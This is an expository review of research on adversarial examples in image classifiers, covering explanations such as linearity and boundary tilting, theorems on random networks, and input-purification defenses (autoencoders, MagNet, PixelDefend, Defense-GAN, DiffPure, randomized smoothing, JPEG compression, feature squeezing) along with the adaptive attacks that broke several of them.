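Goodfellow and colleagues rejected the idea that adversarial examples lie in small pockets, but they agreed that models fail away from ordinary data. A linear score keeps growing as an input moves in one direction, so a nearly linear network should be very confident about inputs unlike anything in its training set. They tested this with 10,000 images of pure Gaussian noise, counting an error whenever a model gave any digit a probability above 0.5. A maxout network made this error on 98.35% of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8%, and a softmax classifier made it on 59.8%.

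They concluded that models built from linear parts behave reasonably only on "a very thin manifold encompassing the training data". The two views therefore differ mainly on the shape of the regions that a model gets wrong. In the pocket view, these regions are rare exceptions in a space that the model mostly labels correctly, while in the linearity view, the model mislabels most of the space.

### Linear classifiers that are hard to fool

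Tanay and Griffin objected to the dot-product argument. The shift ε·m·n grows with the number of pixels, but the original score w·x grows too if the weights and pixels keep the same distributions. The ratio between them matters, and it would then stay constant.

They enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 by interpolation, and added light noise to both versions. They trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the flat boundary with the widest gap between two classes, on each version. Both SVMs misclassified 2.7% of the test digits. Fooling them on 99% of the digits took changes with an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread evenly over the pixels, both changes are about 0.16 per pixel. The large images were therefore no easier to attack, even though they had 51 times as many pixels.

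Whether the number of pixels matters depends on how well the weights line up with the image. Suppose an image has n pixels, every weight has size m and every pixel has size a. If all the products wᵢxᵢ are positive, the score is m·a·n, and an attacker needs ε = a to cancel it, however many pixels there are. If the products have random signs, most of them cancel, so the score is about m·a·√n and ε = a/√n is enough. Interpolation doesn't change the alignment, so the enlarged digits resemble the first case. The experiment refutes the claim that high dimension alone makes linear classifiers vulnerable, but high dimension can still make a classifier vulnerable when its weights line up poorly with the images.

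Tanay and Griffin also constructed a problem that a linear classifier solves without being vulnerable. Their images had 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half. The right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class separated them perfectly, with weights near zero on the left and nearly equal weights on the right. To reach the boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half gray, which a person would also see as halfway between the classes. Linearity is therefore not sufficient to produce adversarial examples.

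Finally, Tanay and Griffin doubted that the effect in linear classifiers could explain the one in deep networks, because the changes that fool them look so different. Those that fool a linear classifier on 3s and 7s are plainly visible and resemble the average 3 minus the average 7, while those that fool GoogLeNet, a deep network for ImageNet, look like faint noise.

### Boundary tilting

In place of linearity, Tanay and Griffin blamed the tilted boundary of their off-manifold account. They measured its tilt against the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose average image is closer. Its boundary crosses the line between the two averages at the midpoint, at a right angle. Suppose another flat boundary passes through the same midpoint, with a weight vector at an angle δ to that of the nearest-centroid classifier. Its distance from each average is

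½·D·cos δ,

where D is the distance between the averages. As δ approaches 90 degrees, this distance shrinks to zero, and a tiny change is enough to cross the boundary.

A tilted boundary can still classify ordinary images well. If the images hardly vary in some direction, tilting the boundary along that direction changes few of their labels. Tanay and Griffin calculated an example with normally distributed data whose variance in one direction is a millionth of that in another. Increasing the tilt from 9 to 81 degrees changes 0.2% of the labels but brings the boundary about six times closer to the average of each class.

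Overfitting can produce such a tilt. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the images in their two-class problem with pure noise, so that no general rule could separate the classes perfectly. An SVM with regularization, which accepts some training errors in exchange for a simpler boundary, tilted by only about 3 degrees. Without regularization, the SVM fitted every noise image and tilted by 87 degrees. Barely visible, noise-like changes then fooled this SVM, which was still linear, much as they fool GoogLeNet. On the 3s and 7s, weakening the regularization raised the tilt from about 4 to 83 degrees, and the test error was lowest at an intermediate setting.

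Tanay and Griffin suspected that deep networks have a nonlinear version of the same tilt, which suitable regularization might correct. They did not test this on deep networks and knew of no effective way to regularize them. The idea also does not easily explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks trained on separate sets of images, since those networks should overfit in different ways.

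### Theorems about random networks

Later mathematical work revived the linearity view for networks with random weights. It starts with a linear boundary w·x = 0, where the weight vector w points in a random direction in d dimensions. Such a vector is usually poorly aligned with an input x, so the distance from x to the boundary is typically about ‖x‖/√d. For a CIFAR-10 image, with d = 3,072, this is roughly 2% of the image's norm. It was not yet known whether a network with hidden layers behaves the same way.

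Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* that, for most random ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before, most inputs x have an adversarial example within a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the input dimension. An attacker can find it by following the gradient in very small steps. The proof shows that the gradient stays large throughout a ball around the input, so the output eventually changes sign along this path. It does not show that the network is nearly linear, because that would also require the gradient to keep nearly the same direction.

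Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, supplied this step. They studied the function

f(x) = (1/√k)·Σ aⱼψ(wⱼ·x),

where k is the number of hidden units, ψ is their response curve, the wⱼ are random weight vectors and each aⱼ is randomly +1 or −1. The sign of f(x) is the label. For an input of length √d, they proved three facts that hold with high probability:

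- The output f(x) is no larger than a constant.
- The gradient is at least as long as a constant.
- The gradient barely changes over distances much smaller than √d, because the units' contributions to the curvature have random signs and largely cancel.

Bubeck and colleagues proved that one gradient step of constant length flips the label, where the step is only about 1/√d as long as the input and d is the number of input dimensions. The theorem requires the number of hidden units to be below an exponential function of d, and for ReLU units it also requires more hidden units than input dimensions. They described the result as a theoretical confirmation of the 2014 hypothesis.

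Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to any fixed number of layers, provided that the layers' widths do not differ too extremely. They also found that if the depth grows fast enough with the input dimension, a random ReLU network computes a nearly constant function, which has no adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) removed the conditions on width.

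These results concern fully connected networks, while most image classifiers are convolutional and apply the same small filters across the whole image. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proved that random convolutional networks also have adversarial examples, but at a larger distance from the original input than necessary and without a method for finding them. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) reduced the distance to the order of ‖x‖/√d, essentially the smallest possible, and proved that one gradient step is enough to find them. The proof covers smooth versions of ReLU but not ReLU itself, and it requires a fixed depth.

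### From random to trained networks

A random network has learned nothing, so flipping its label does not turn a right answer into a wrong one. Its outputs are small because its weights are unrelated to the image. Training changes this, and Tanay and Griffin's black-and-white problem shows that a trained linear classifier can align with the data well enough to be robust.

Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks remain nearly linear and are vulnerable for that reason. Daniely and Schacham ran a small test on networks trained to tell even digits from odd ones. They scaled the images to a length of 28, the square root of 784, so that ‖x‖/√d was 1. For most of 1,000 digits, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units of the original image. That distance fits the theory, but a search with many steps is little evidence of whether the networks are nearly linear.

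Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks*, extended part of the theory to networks that training has moved only slightly from their random starting weights. They looked at the adversarial changes without the images and labeled each change with the class of its original image. In a two-layer ReLU network with two classes, a single linear classifier separates all the changes by label with high probability. This is because the gradients at different inputs all have a positive dot product with one fixed vector, the sum of the hidden units' weight vectors, each multiplied by its output weight. Bubeck and colleagues had noted that a step along this vector fools their random ReLU networks whatever the input. Both results support Goodfellow and colleagues' claim that the direction of a change matters more than the point where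 it starts.

When Zhang and colleagues trained a standard image network on CIFAR-10 with larger steps, the separation became less clean. But a linear classifier still labeled the changes more accurately than any linear classifier labels the images themselves. Proofs for networks whose weights have moved far from their starting values during training need special data. For example, *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) covers trained two-layer ReLU networks but essentially requires data in clusters whose centers are nearly perpendicular to one another.

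A robust network can also be nearly linear. Bartlett and colleagues mention a 2019 training method by Qin and others that keeps networks nearly linear around each image and still makes them resistant to attack. In a linear region, a change within the budget raises the loss by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, so the label cannot flip if the gradient is small enough. Some networks resist a single FGSM step but not many small ones, so they have adversarial examples even where the linear approximation is poor. Near-linearity makes adversarial examples easy to find, but how close they are to the original image depends on the size and direction of the gradient.

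### Controlled tests and newer explanations

*Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* tested the effect of linearity, with other factors held fixed, by training small ReLU networks on MNIST with different amounts of weight decay and attacking them with FGSM. The accuracy curves crossed repeatedly as the attack grew stronger, so linearity had no clear effect on the number of errors. The confidence curves stayed well apart, which linked linearity to how confident the networks were when wrong. But weight decay makes a network's response less steep without necessarily making it less linear, so this is mainly a test of steepness.

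They also replaced the final layer with two alternatives that have no linear weights and whose class probabilities need not add up to one. These networks kept much more of their accuracy under strong attacks, and their confidence fell as the attack grew stronger. The only attack tested was FGSM, so gradient masking could account for some of the gain.

Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, questioned whether the linearity view explains anything particular to neural networks. That view centers on why chosen changes to an input do great damage while random ones do little. They showed that the best possible classifier has the same weakness. In one of their examples, both that classifier and a neural network can tolerate random changes about √d times as large as the worst chosen ones. For both kinds of change, the network's limit is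 lower than the best classifier's by a further factor of √d.

Gao and colleagues give an example with d images of d random pixels each, where every image is its own class. The images lie about √(2d) apart, so a classifier that picks the nearest one tolerates any change up to half that distance, or about 39 when d is 3,072. They compare it with a linear network that outputs exactly 1 for the correct class and 0 for all the others. To output 0 for every other image, the network can use only the part of each image that is perpendicular to all the rest. This part is so small that an attacker can cancel it with a change whose length does not grow with d. Gao and colleagues call this feature compression. Like Tanay and Griffin, they trace the weakness to the direction of the gradient, although a problem with one random image per class is very different from ordinary image recognition.

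Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, proposed superposition as a cause of adversarial examples. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, so changing one feature also affects others. In small artificial models, they found that changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and that changing robustness through adversarial training changed superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image network, they showed only the second effect. It therefore remains possible that adversarial training reduces both superposition and vulnerability in real networks without one causing the other.

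## Denoising autoencoders and other ways to clean the input

If adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, a defender can leave the classifier unchanged and move each input back toward the manifold before classifying it. But under the linearity view, the program that cleans the input should have the same weakness as the classifier, because it is usually a neural network too.

### How an autoencoder cleans an image

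An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which turns the image x into a shorter list of numbers called the code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from the code. Training reduces the reconstruction error ‖x − A(x)‖², where A is the whole network. Because the code is too short to describe every possible image, the autoencoder keeps the patterns that the training images share and loses much of the rest.

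To train a denoising autoencoder, a developer adds random noise to each image and trains the network to return the clean original. For a noisy image x̃, the best possible output is the average of all the clean images that could have produced it, weighted by how likely each one is. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, this average equals

x̃ + σ²·∇log p(x̃),

where p is the probability density of noisy images. The correction points toward regions where images are more common. If an adversarial change points away from the manifold, the correction should undo most of it, even if training included no adversarial examples. A change along the manifold would survive, because it leads to another plausible image.

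### Gu and Rigazio's experiment

Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, tested this idea on four MNIST classifiers. They used the L-BFGS attack from 2013 with the same constant c for all images, rather than searching for a new c for each one. The attack fooled every classifier on at least 99.6% of the digits.

Adding noise or blurring the input only partly countered the adversarial changes. The researchers then trained an autoencoder with layers of 784, 256, 128, 256 and 784 units to turn adversarial digits back into the originals. They also trained it to reproduce clean digits so that it would leave ordinary inputs unchanged. For comparison, they trained a plain denoising autoencoder on digits with Gaussian noise instead of adversarial examples.

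| Classifier | Error on adversarial digits after the autoencoder | Error after the plain denoising version (noise 0.1) | Distortion needed to fool the classifier alone | Distortion needed to fool autoencoder and classifier together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 100 units | 2.3% | 5.0% | 0.084 | 0.049 |
| Two layers of 200 units | 2.2% | 4.9% | 0.087 | 0.051 |
| Autoencoder-based, 400 units | 2.7% | 11.5% | 0.098 | 0.043 |
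| Convolutional | 2.6% | 9.1% | 0.095 | 0.038 |

The first column of results is for autoencoders trained on adversarial examples for the same classifier. The autoencoders also worked on examples made for the other classifiers, with errors of at most 9.2%. Gu and Rigazio concluded that adversarial noise has a simple structure. The success of the plain autoencoder fits the off-manifold account particularly well, because that autoencoder had learned to remove only Gaussian noise.

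The last two columns show the opposite result. An attacker who knows about the autoencoder can treat it and the classifier as one longer network and run the same search on the pair. Against this attack, the combined networks were easier to fool than the classifiers alone, requiring a distortion of only 0.038 to 0.051 rather than 0.084 to 0.098.

Gu and Rigazio suggested that the autoencoder has more blind spots because its training ignores the classification objective. The autoencoder learns to match pixels, but a small pixel error can matter a great deal to the classifier. If a cleaned digit is about as far from the decision boundary as the original, the autoencoder must stretch a change of 0.038 to at least 0.095, a factor of 2.5. Moving each input to the nearest point of a flat manifold would never stretch a change, so the autoencoder was not acting as a projection in the directions that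 the new attack found.

Gu and Rigazio's printed formula for distortion is Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²/n, without the square root that Szegedy and colleagues used. This is probably a misprint, because without the root a distortion of 0.084 would mean a typical change of 0.29 per pixel, which is too large to match the "tiny" noise they describe. Under either reading, the autoencoder and classifier together are easier to fool than the classifier alone. The change needed to fool them is 41% to 60% smaller with the root and roughly 23% to 37% smaller without it. Gu and Rigazio concluded that a defender has to train the whole system together, and they turned to penalizing how steeply its output changes with its input.

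### MagNet

In *MagNet*, Meng and Chen (2017) kept the autoencoder separate from the classifier. They assumed that natural images for a task lie on a manifold with far fewer dimensions than the input space, and that adversarial examples very probably lie off it. MagNet rejects inputs far from the manifold and repairs those close to it.

The detector rejects an input x if the reconstruction error ‖x − A(x)‖ of an autoencoder A, trained on clean images, exceeds a threshold. Meng and Chen set the threshold so that each MNIST detector would reject at most 0.1% of clean validation digits. For CIFAR-10 they added a detector that compares the classifier's probabilities for x with those for A(x). A large difference is suspicious because a normal image should keep its label after reconstruction. Inputs that pass go through another autoencoder, the reformer, and then to the classifier.

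Meng and Chen first tested MagNet against attackers who knew the classifier but not the defense, and counted either a rejection or a correct label as a success. On MNIST, MagNet succeeded on at least 99% of adversarial examples for nine of ten attacks, and on 92% for the tenth. On CIFAR-10, its success rates ranged from 76% to 100%, but it lowered accuracy on clean images from 90.6% to 86.8%.

When they gave the attacker the reformer's parameters, every adversarial example fooled the classifier, so they claimed security only against an attacker who knows everything except the parameters. To keep the parameters unpredictable, they trained eight different autoencoders and picked one at random for each test. Accuracy was about 81% against an attacker who had targeted one of the eight. This figure mostly reflects the number of autoencoders. The attack almost always worked on the autoencoder it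 targeted, and the classifier was about 92% accurate with the other seven, so the average is about seven-eighths of 92%.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, got around the secrecy by training 32 autoencoders and searching for changes that fooled all of them. These changes also fooled the defender's autoencoders in 99% of cases on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. Unlike Gu and Rigazio's autoencoder, MagNet made the attack somewhat harder. The average change had to grow from 1.64 to 2.25 in the L2 norm on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10, but it remained small. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) describes earlier tests in which MagNet was less effective against attacks that used a different norm, keeping the sum of the absolute pixel changes small, even though the attacker was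 unaware of MagNet.

Carlini and Wagner also broke APE-GAN, a similar defense whose cleaning network learns from FGSM examples. As in Gu and Rigazio's experiment, the attack made the cleaning network amplify the perturbation instead of removing it. The average distance from the original digit was 4.3 for the adversarial image and 5.8 for the network's output.

### Cleaning with a model of the data

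An autoencoder has only an implicit picture of which images are common. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, replaced it with PixelCNN, a generative model that computes a probability for each image. PixelCNN predicts each pixel value from the ones before it and multiplies the predictions:

p(x) = Π p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

Song and colleagues hypothesized that adversarial examples mostly lie in low-probability regions of the training distribution, whichever attack produced them. PixelCNN gave them much lower probabilities than ordinary CIFAR-10 images. But random noise of up to eight brightness steps per pixel also lowered the probability, and an ordinary ResNet still labeled 87% of the noisy images correctly. An iterative gradient attack of the same size reduced the ResNet's accuracy to 0%. Low probability alone therefore does not make a classifier fail. Song and colleagues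 attributed the difference in accuracy to a bias that many networks share.

PixelDefend looks for the most probable image within a fixed L-infinity distance of the input. An exact search would take too long, so PixelDefend goes through the image pixel by pixel and picks the most probable value within the allowed range. On CIFAR-10, with a maximum distance of 8/255, this raised a ResNet's accuracy under the strongest attack tested from 0% to 46%. Combining PixelDefend with adversarial training raised it to 70%.

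Song and colleagues expected attacks on the whole PixelDefend system to be difficult. When they ran a gradient attack through every step of the cleaning, the gradients vanished, and ten hours of computation on 100 images produced nothing that fooled PixelDefend. Athalye and colleagues got around this with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, computing gradients as if the cleaning step returned its input unchanged. Accuracy fell to 9% at a perturbation budget of 0.031. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier gave no more robustness than adversarial training alone.

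Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, used a generative adversarial network. Its generator G learns to turn a short random code z into a realistic image, while a second network learns to tell the generated images from real ones. Samangouei and colleagues assumed that real images lie close to the set of images G can produce, and that adversarial examples lie farther away. To classify x, Defense-GAN searches for the code

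z* = argmin ‖G(z) − x‖²

with 200 gradient steps from each of ten starting points. The classifier then receives G(z*) and never the attacker's own pixels. On MNIST, four classifiers kept between 91.6% and 98.9% accuracy under three white-box attacks.

Samangouei and colleagues credited this partly to the search, since an attacker has to pass gradients through all of its steps. One of their attacks had no limit on the size of the change but succeeded on at most 30% of the digits. Athalye and colleagues took this as a sign of gradient masking.

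Athalye and colleagues tested the assumption about the manifold directly by searching over codes rather than pixels:

minimize ‖G(z) − x‖² + c·loss(G(z)).

G can produce every image this search tries, so a perfect version of Defense-GAN would pass each one on unchanged. The search always succeeded, with changes about one and a half times as large as those needed to fool an undefended classifier. Adversarial examples therefore exist on the manifold that the defense uses. However, that manifold only approximates the real one, and G may produce images that no one would write as digits.

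These examples did not fool the real Defense-GAN, because its imperfect search moved them to other images. A second attack with approximate gradients reduced its accuracy to 55%. The remaining robustness came at least partly from the imperfect search, so it is weak evidence for the manifold assumption.

### A denoiser guided by the classifier

If Gu and Rigazio were right, a denoiser should do better when its training takes the classification task into account. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017) tested this on ImageNet. They first trained a denoiser to match the clean pixels. For perturbations of up to 16/255, it reduced the average difference between the input and the clean image from 0.044 to 0.016, but the classifier's accuracy stayed at 14%. The remaining noise grew from layer to layer, and by the top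 of the network it was almost as large as without the denoiser.

They therefore trained the denoiser D to minimize

‖f_l(D(x′)) − f_l(x)‖₁,

where x′ is an adversarial version of the image x and f_l is the classifier's output at a high layer, for example the logits. Accuracy rose to 69% at the same budget, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 76.7% to 76.2%. A version of this defense took first place among 107 teams in a 2017 competition at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

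The guided denoiser did not rely on the manifold assumption. Its output contained more pixel noise than the adversarial images did. Liao and colleagues explained that it removes some of the attacker's change and adds one of its own that helps the classifier.

All of these tests used attacks made against classifiers without the denoiser, and Liao and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that their "white-box" attacks were oblivious to the defense. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, applied ordinary PGD to the denoiser and classifier together. Accuracy fell to 0% at a perturbation budget of 4/255, and the attack could produce any chosen label. Training the denoiser with information about the classification task was therefore not enough to protect the classifier. The denoiser had learned from a fixed set of adversarial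 images generated without it, so its training never penalized weaknesses in the combined system.

### Diffusion purification

Cleaning became a serious rival to adversarial training again in 2022, when researchers began to use diffusion models. A diffusion model generates images by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which starts from the attacker's image x′ instead of pure noise. It first mixes the image with Gaussian noise n:

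x_t = √α·x′ + √(1−α)·n.

The number α falls from 1 toward 0 as the noise increases. The diffusion model then removes the noise, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. Each removal step uses an estimate of ∇log p at the current noise level, the same quantity that appears in the denoising autoencoder's correction. The added noise is meant to mask the adversarial change so that the model rebuilds the image from its larger features.

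Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and adversarial images become harder to tell apart as noise increases. But so do the distributions of cats and dogs, so the noise must be strong enough to hide the attack and weak enough to leave the subject recognizable. A second theorem bounds the distance between the purified image x̂ and the clean original x:

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖r‖ + (terms that grow with the amount of noise),

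where r is the adversarial change. The bound is smallest when DiffPure adds no noise, and it is then simply ‖r‖. It limits how much purification can damage the picture, but it does not prove that purification removes any of the adversarial change.

In its first evaluations, DiffPure beat the best adversarially trained models against AutoAttack by up to 5.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 7.7 on ImageNet. Its lead was as much as 36 points on kinds of attack that those models had not been trained to resist. Unlike adversarial training, DiffPure did not require retraining the classifier.

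### How accurate gradients changed the results

These figures depend on how well the attacker can compute a gradient through the purification. Standard backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every denoising step, so its memory use grows with the number of steps. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation backward through the denoising steps and needs only a fixed amount of memory. In theory the gradient is exact, but in practice numerical errors build up.

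Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the adjoint method with a surrogate process that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps. The surrogate is short enough for ordinary backpropagation, and its gradient is close to that of the full process. They combined it with PGD and averaged the gradient over 20 random draws per step. DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 fell from 74.4% with the adjoint method to 46.8% with the surrogate.

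The usual attacks had also been misleading in other ways. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, which had broken PixelDefend, left DiffPure with 81% accuracy, and AutoAttack left it with 64% even with the surrogate gradients. A related defense from *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (2022), which steers the denoising to keep the result close to the input, fell from 75.6% to 24.1%. DISCO, a cleaning defense without a diffusion model, fell from 47% to 0%.

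DiffPure's 46.8% is about level with that of the adversarially trained model that Mądry and colleagues presented in 2017. It is far below the first claims but well above an ordinary classifier's 0%, so diffusion purification seems to provide some real robustness, although the figure is still an upper bound.

Later work has largely accepted the correction. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a second estimate of 45.8%, close to Lee and Kim's. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) and *NADD* (2026), which both propose new purifiers, also acknowledge the problem with adjoint gradients. Researchers still disagree about how to treat randomness. If a purifier leads to the right label for an adversarial image in 90% of random draws, it will probably withstand a single try, but an attacker who can submit the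 image 20 times and needs to succeed only once will do so with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%.

The other obstacle is the amount of computation that adaptive attacks need. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) tests its purifier on only 512 images for this reason. In *Keep It Real* (2025), an attack on a diffusion purifier took two days on two high-end GPUs. The attack started from 64 correctly classified images, and the estimated worst-case accuracy after 100 steps was 14.1%. This is weak evidence about purifiers in general, because the sample is small and a random purifier sometimes causes errors even without an attack.

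One response is to remove the randomness. *PurSAMERE* (2026) presents a deterministic purifier and gives the attacker its random seed, but its main adaptive test again uses approximate gradients. DiffPure's drop from 81% to 47% shows how much such a test can overestimate robustness. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) instead aims to make exact gradients practical to compute. It describes purifiers that rely on randomness as particularly susceptible to adaptive attacks once the gradients are accurate.

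### Denoised smoothing, a version with a proof

Randomized smoothing avoids the dispute over gradients because its guarantee does not depend on any attack. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. Denoised smoothing first passes each noisy copy through a denoiser, which may be a diffusion model, so that a classifier trained on clean images can handle it.

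Suppose the winning label would receive a share p of the votes, with p above one half, if the number of copies were unlimited. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that no change to the input with an L2 norm below

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the winner. Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

The proof compares two clouds of noisy copies, one around the original input and one around the changed input. If the change δ is short compared with σ, the clouds overlap so much that the vote cannot shift far. The greatest possible shift occurs when the classifier has a flat boundary at a right angle to δ. The winner's share then drops from p to

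Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than R. For any other classifier with the same p, the share drops by no more than this. The proof makes no assumption about pockets or the data manifold. A better denoiser helps only by raising p.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is 0.58. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the usual L-infinity budget, produces an L2 norm of 1.74, three times as large as R, so the guarantee does not cover that budget. More noise would increase R if p stayed the same, but it also makes the images harder to classify, which lowers p. A defender also has to estimate p by running the classifier on many noisy copies of each image, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of statistical confidence. The guarantee is that the label will stay the same within the radius, whether or not that label is correct.

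## Blurring, quantizing and compressing the input

A defender can disturb an adversarial change without training a denoiser, by adding noise, blurring the picture, rounding its pixel values or saving it as a JPEG file. These methods take very little computation, and there are two reasons they might help. First, on the pocket view, almost any nudge should move an image out of a small pocket. Second, an attack that brightens one pixel and darkens the next adds fine detail, or high-frequency content. Blurring averages neighboring pixels, so changes of +0.1 and −0.1 cancel out. It barely affects a low-frequency change, such as a gradual brightening from left to right.

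Adversarial perturbations could be fine patterns without adversarial examples lying in tiny pockets, and vice versa. A fine checkerboard pattern can move an image deep into a large region of wrongly labeled inputs, and blurring would then move it back but random noise would not. If the wrongly labeled region is only a tiny pocket, noise should work about as well as blurring, whatever pattern moved the image there.

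### Gu and Rigazio's noise and blur tests

Gu and Rigazio first assumed that the pockets, which they called blind spots, were "small and localized". They added Gaussian noise to adversarial digits and averaged each classifier's predictions over 20 runs. On the convolutional network, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 at the input and in every hidden layer corrected the predictions for more than 35% of the adversarial digits and slightly reduced accuracy on clean ones. They also tried blurring the 28-pixel-wide digits with Gaussian kernels (averaging windows) of two sizes.

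| Classifier | Clean error: no blur / size 5 / size 11 | Adversarial error: no blur / size 5 / size 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 100 units | 1.8% / 2.6% / 11.3% | 99.9% / 43.5% / 62.8% |
| Two layers of 200 units | 1.6% / 2.5% / 14.8% | 99.9% / 47.0% / 65.5% |
| Autoencoder-based, 400 units | 2.0% / 3.2% / 16.6% | 99.6% / 68.3% / 78.8% |
| Convolutional | 0.9% / 1.2% / 4.0% | 100% / 53.8% / 43.8% |

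Only the convolutional network gained from the larger kernel. For the others, the extra blur damaged the digits more than it damaged the attack.

Gu and Rigazio concluded from the noise test that blind spots are relatively large. The noise moves a digit by about 2.8 in the L2 norm, roughly as far as the attack had moved it, so a blind spot much narrower than that in every direction could not have contained the noisy copies. A flat boundary would explain the result equally well. If an image lies just beyond a flat boundary, noise returns it to the correct side in slightly less than half of the runs, so averaging over the runs does not correct the error.

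They concluded from the blur test that adversarial noise is mostly high-frequency. This inference is weaker, because blurring shrinks any change that contains some fine detail, and an image just past the decision boundary needs only a small change to cross back.

Noise is still useful as one step in a larger defense, as in the diffusion purifiers that researchers were still developing in 2026.

### JPEG compression

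A JPEG encoder separates brightness from color and stores the color at a lower resolution. It then represents each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a sum of 64 cosine patterns, from a flat one to a fine checkerboard. It rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a step that is larger for finer patterns. With a step of 20, a fine pattern of strength 4 is rounded to 0 and disappears.

In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) connected this to the data manifold. Most image datasets consist of JPEG files, so natural images lie within the set of JPEG images. An adversarial change probably moves an image out of that set, and compressing it again should move it back.

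One study attacked an ImageNet network with FGSM and then compressed the images at quality 75 out of 100. At a perturbation size of 1/255, the attack cut accuracy from 58% to 23%, and compression raised it to 48%. At 5/255, compression raised accuracy only from 11% to 26%, and at 10/255 from 9% to 17%.

Dziugaite and colleagues also tested whether any change of the same size would help. They took the change that compression made to each adversarial image, shuffled its values randomly among the pixels, and added the result to the image. Accuracy at the smallest budget was 7%, compared with 48% for real compression. This is strong evidence that not every change of that size helps. It does not show why compression works, because shuffling destroys both the direction toward the JPEG images and the link to fine detail.

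Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested a much rougher change to the input. They printed adversarial images on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone, and a large fraction still fooled the classifier. They measured the effect of such transformations by the destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial images that are classified correctly after the transformation. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, cite their finding that even JPEG compression at quality 10 had a destruction rate of at most 30% for FGSM examples with a perturbation size of 16/255.

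A classifier may also fail on compressed images because its training data contained none. Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017), in *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, therefore retrained a network at nine quality levels, from 100 down to 20. Each of the nine models classified the input at all nine levels, which gave 81 votes. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 29% to 80% against FGSM with a budget of 0.02, and from 27% to 83% against DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the decision boundary as flat to find a very small change that crosses it. Accuracy on clean images did not fall. But both attacks targeted the original model without compression, so these figures measure only how poorly the examples transferred to the ensemble.

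Against DeepFool, the steepest improvement on CIFAR-10 came at quality 100, which removes very little detail. Das and colleagues suggested that DeepFool mainly alters the color channels, which JPEG stores at a lower resolution at every quality level, and that DeepFool's changes are small enough to remove easily. The second explanation does not involve frequency, but *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) credits the benefit of both formats mainly to the suppression of high-frequency content.

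### Rounding, median filters and feature squeezing

Xu and colleagues argued that images can take far more distinct values than a classifier needs, and that this gives attackers unnecessary freedom. Their method, feature squeezing, merges many similar inputs into one. To reduce a pixel x to i bits, they computed

Q(x) = round(x·(2ⁱ − 1)) / (2ⁱ − 1).

With three bits, a pixel can take eight values, spaced 0.143 apart. Suppose an attacker adds 8/255, or 0.031. A pixel at 0.40 becomes 0.431, and both values round to 0.429, so the change disappears. A pixel at 0.49 becomes 0.521, but these values round to 0.429 and 0.571, so rounding makes the change more than four times as large.

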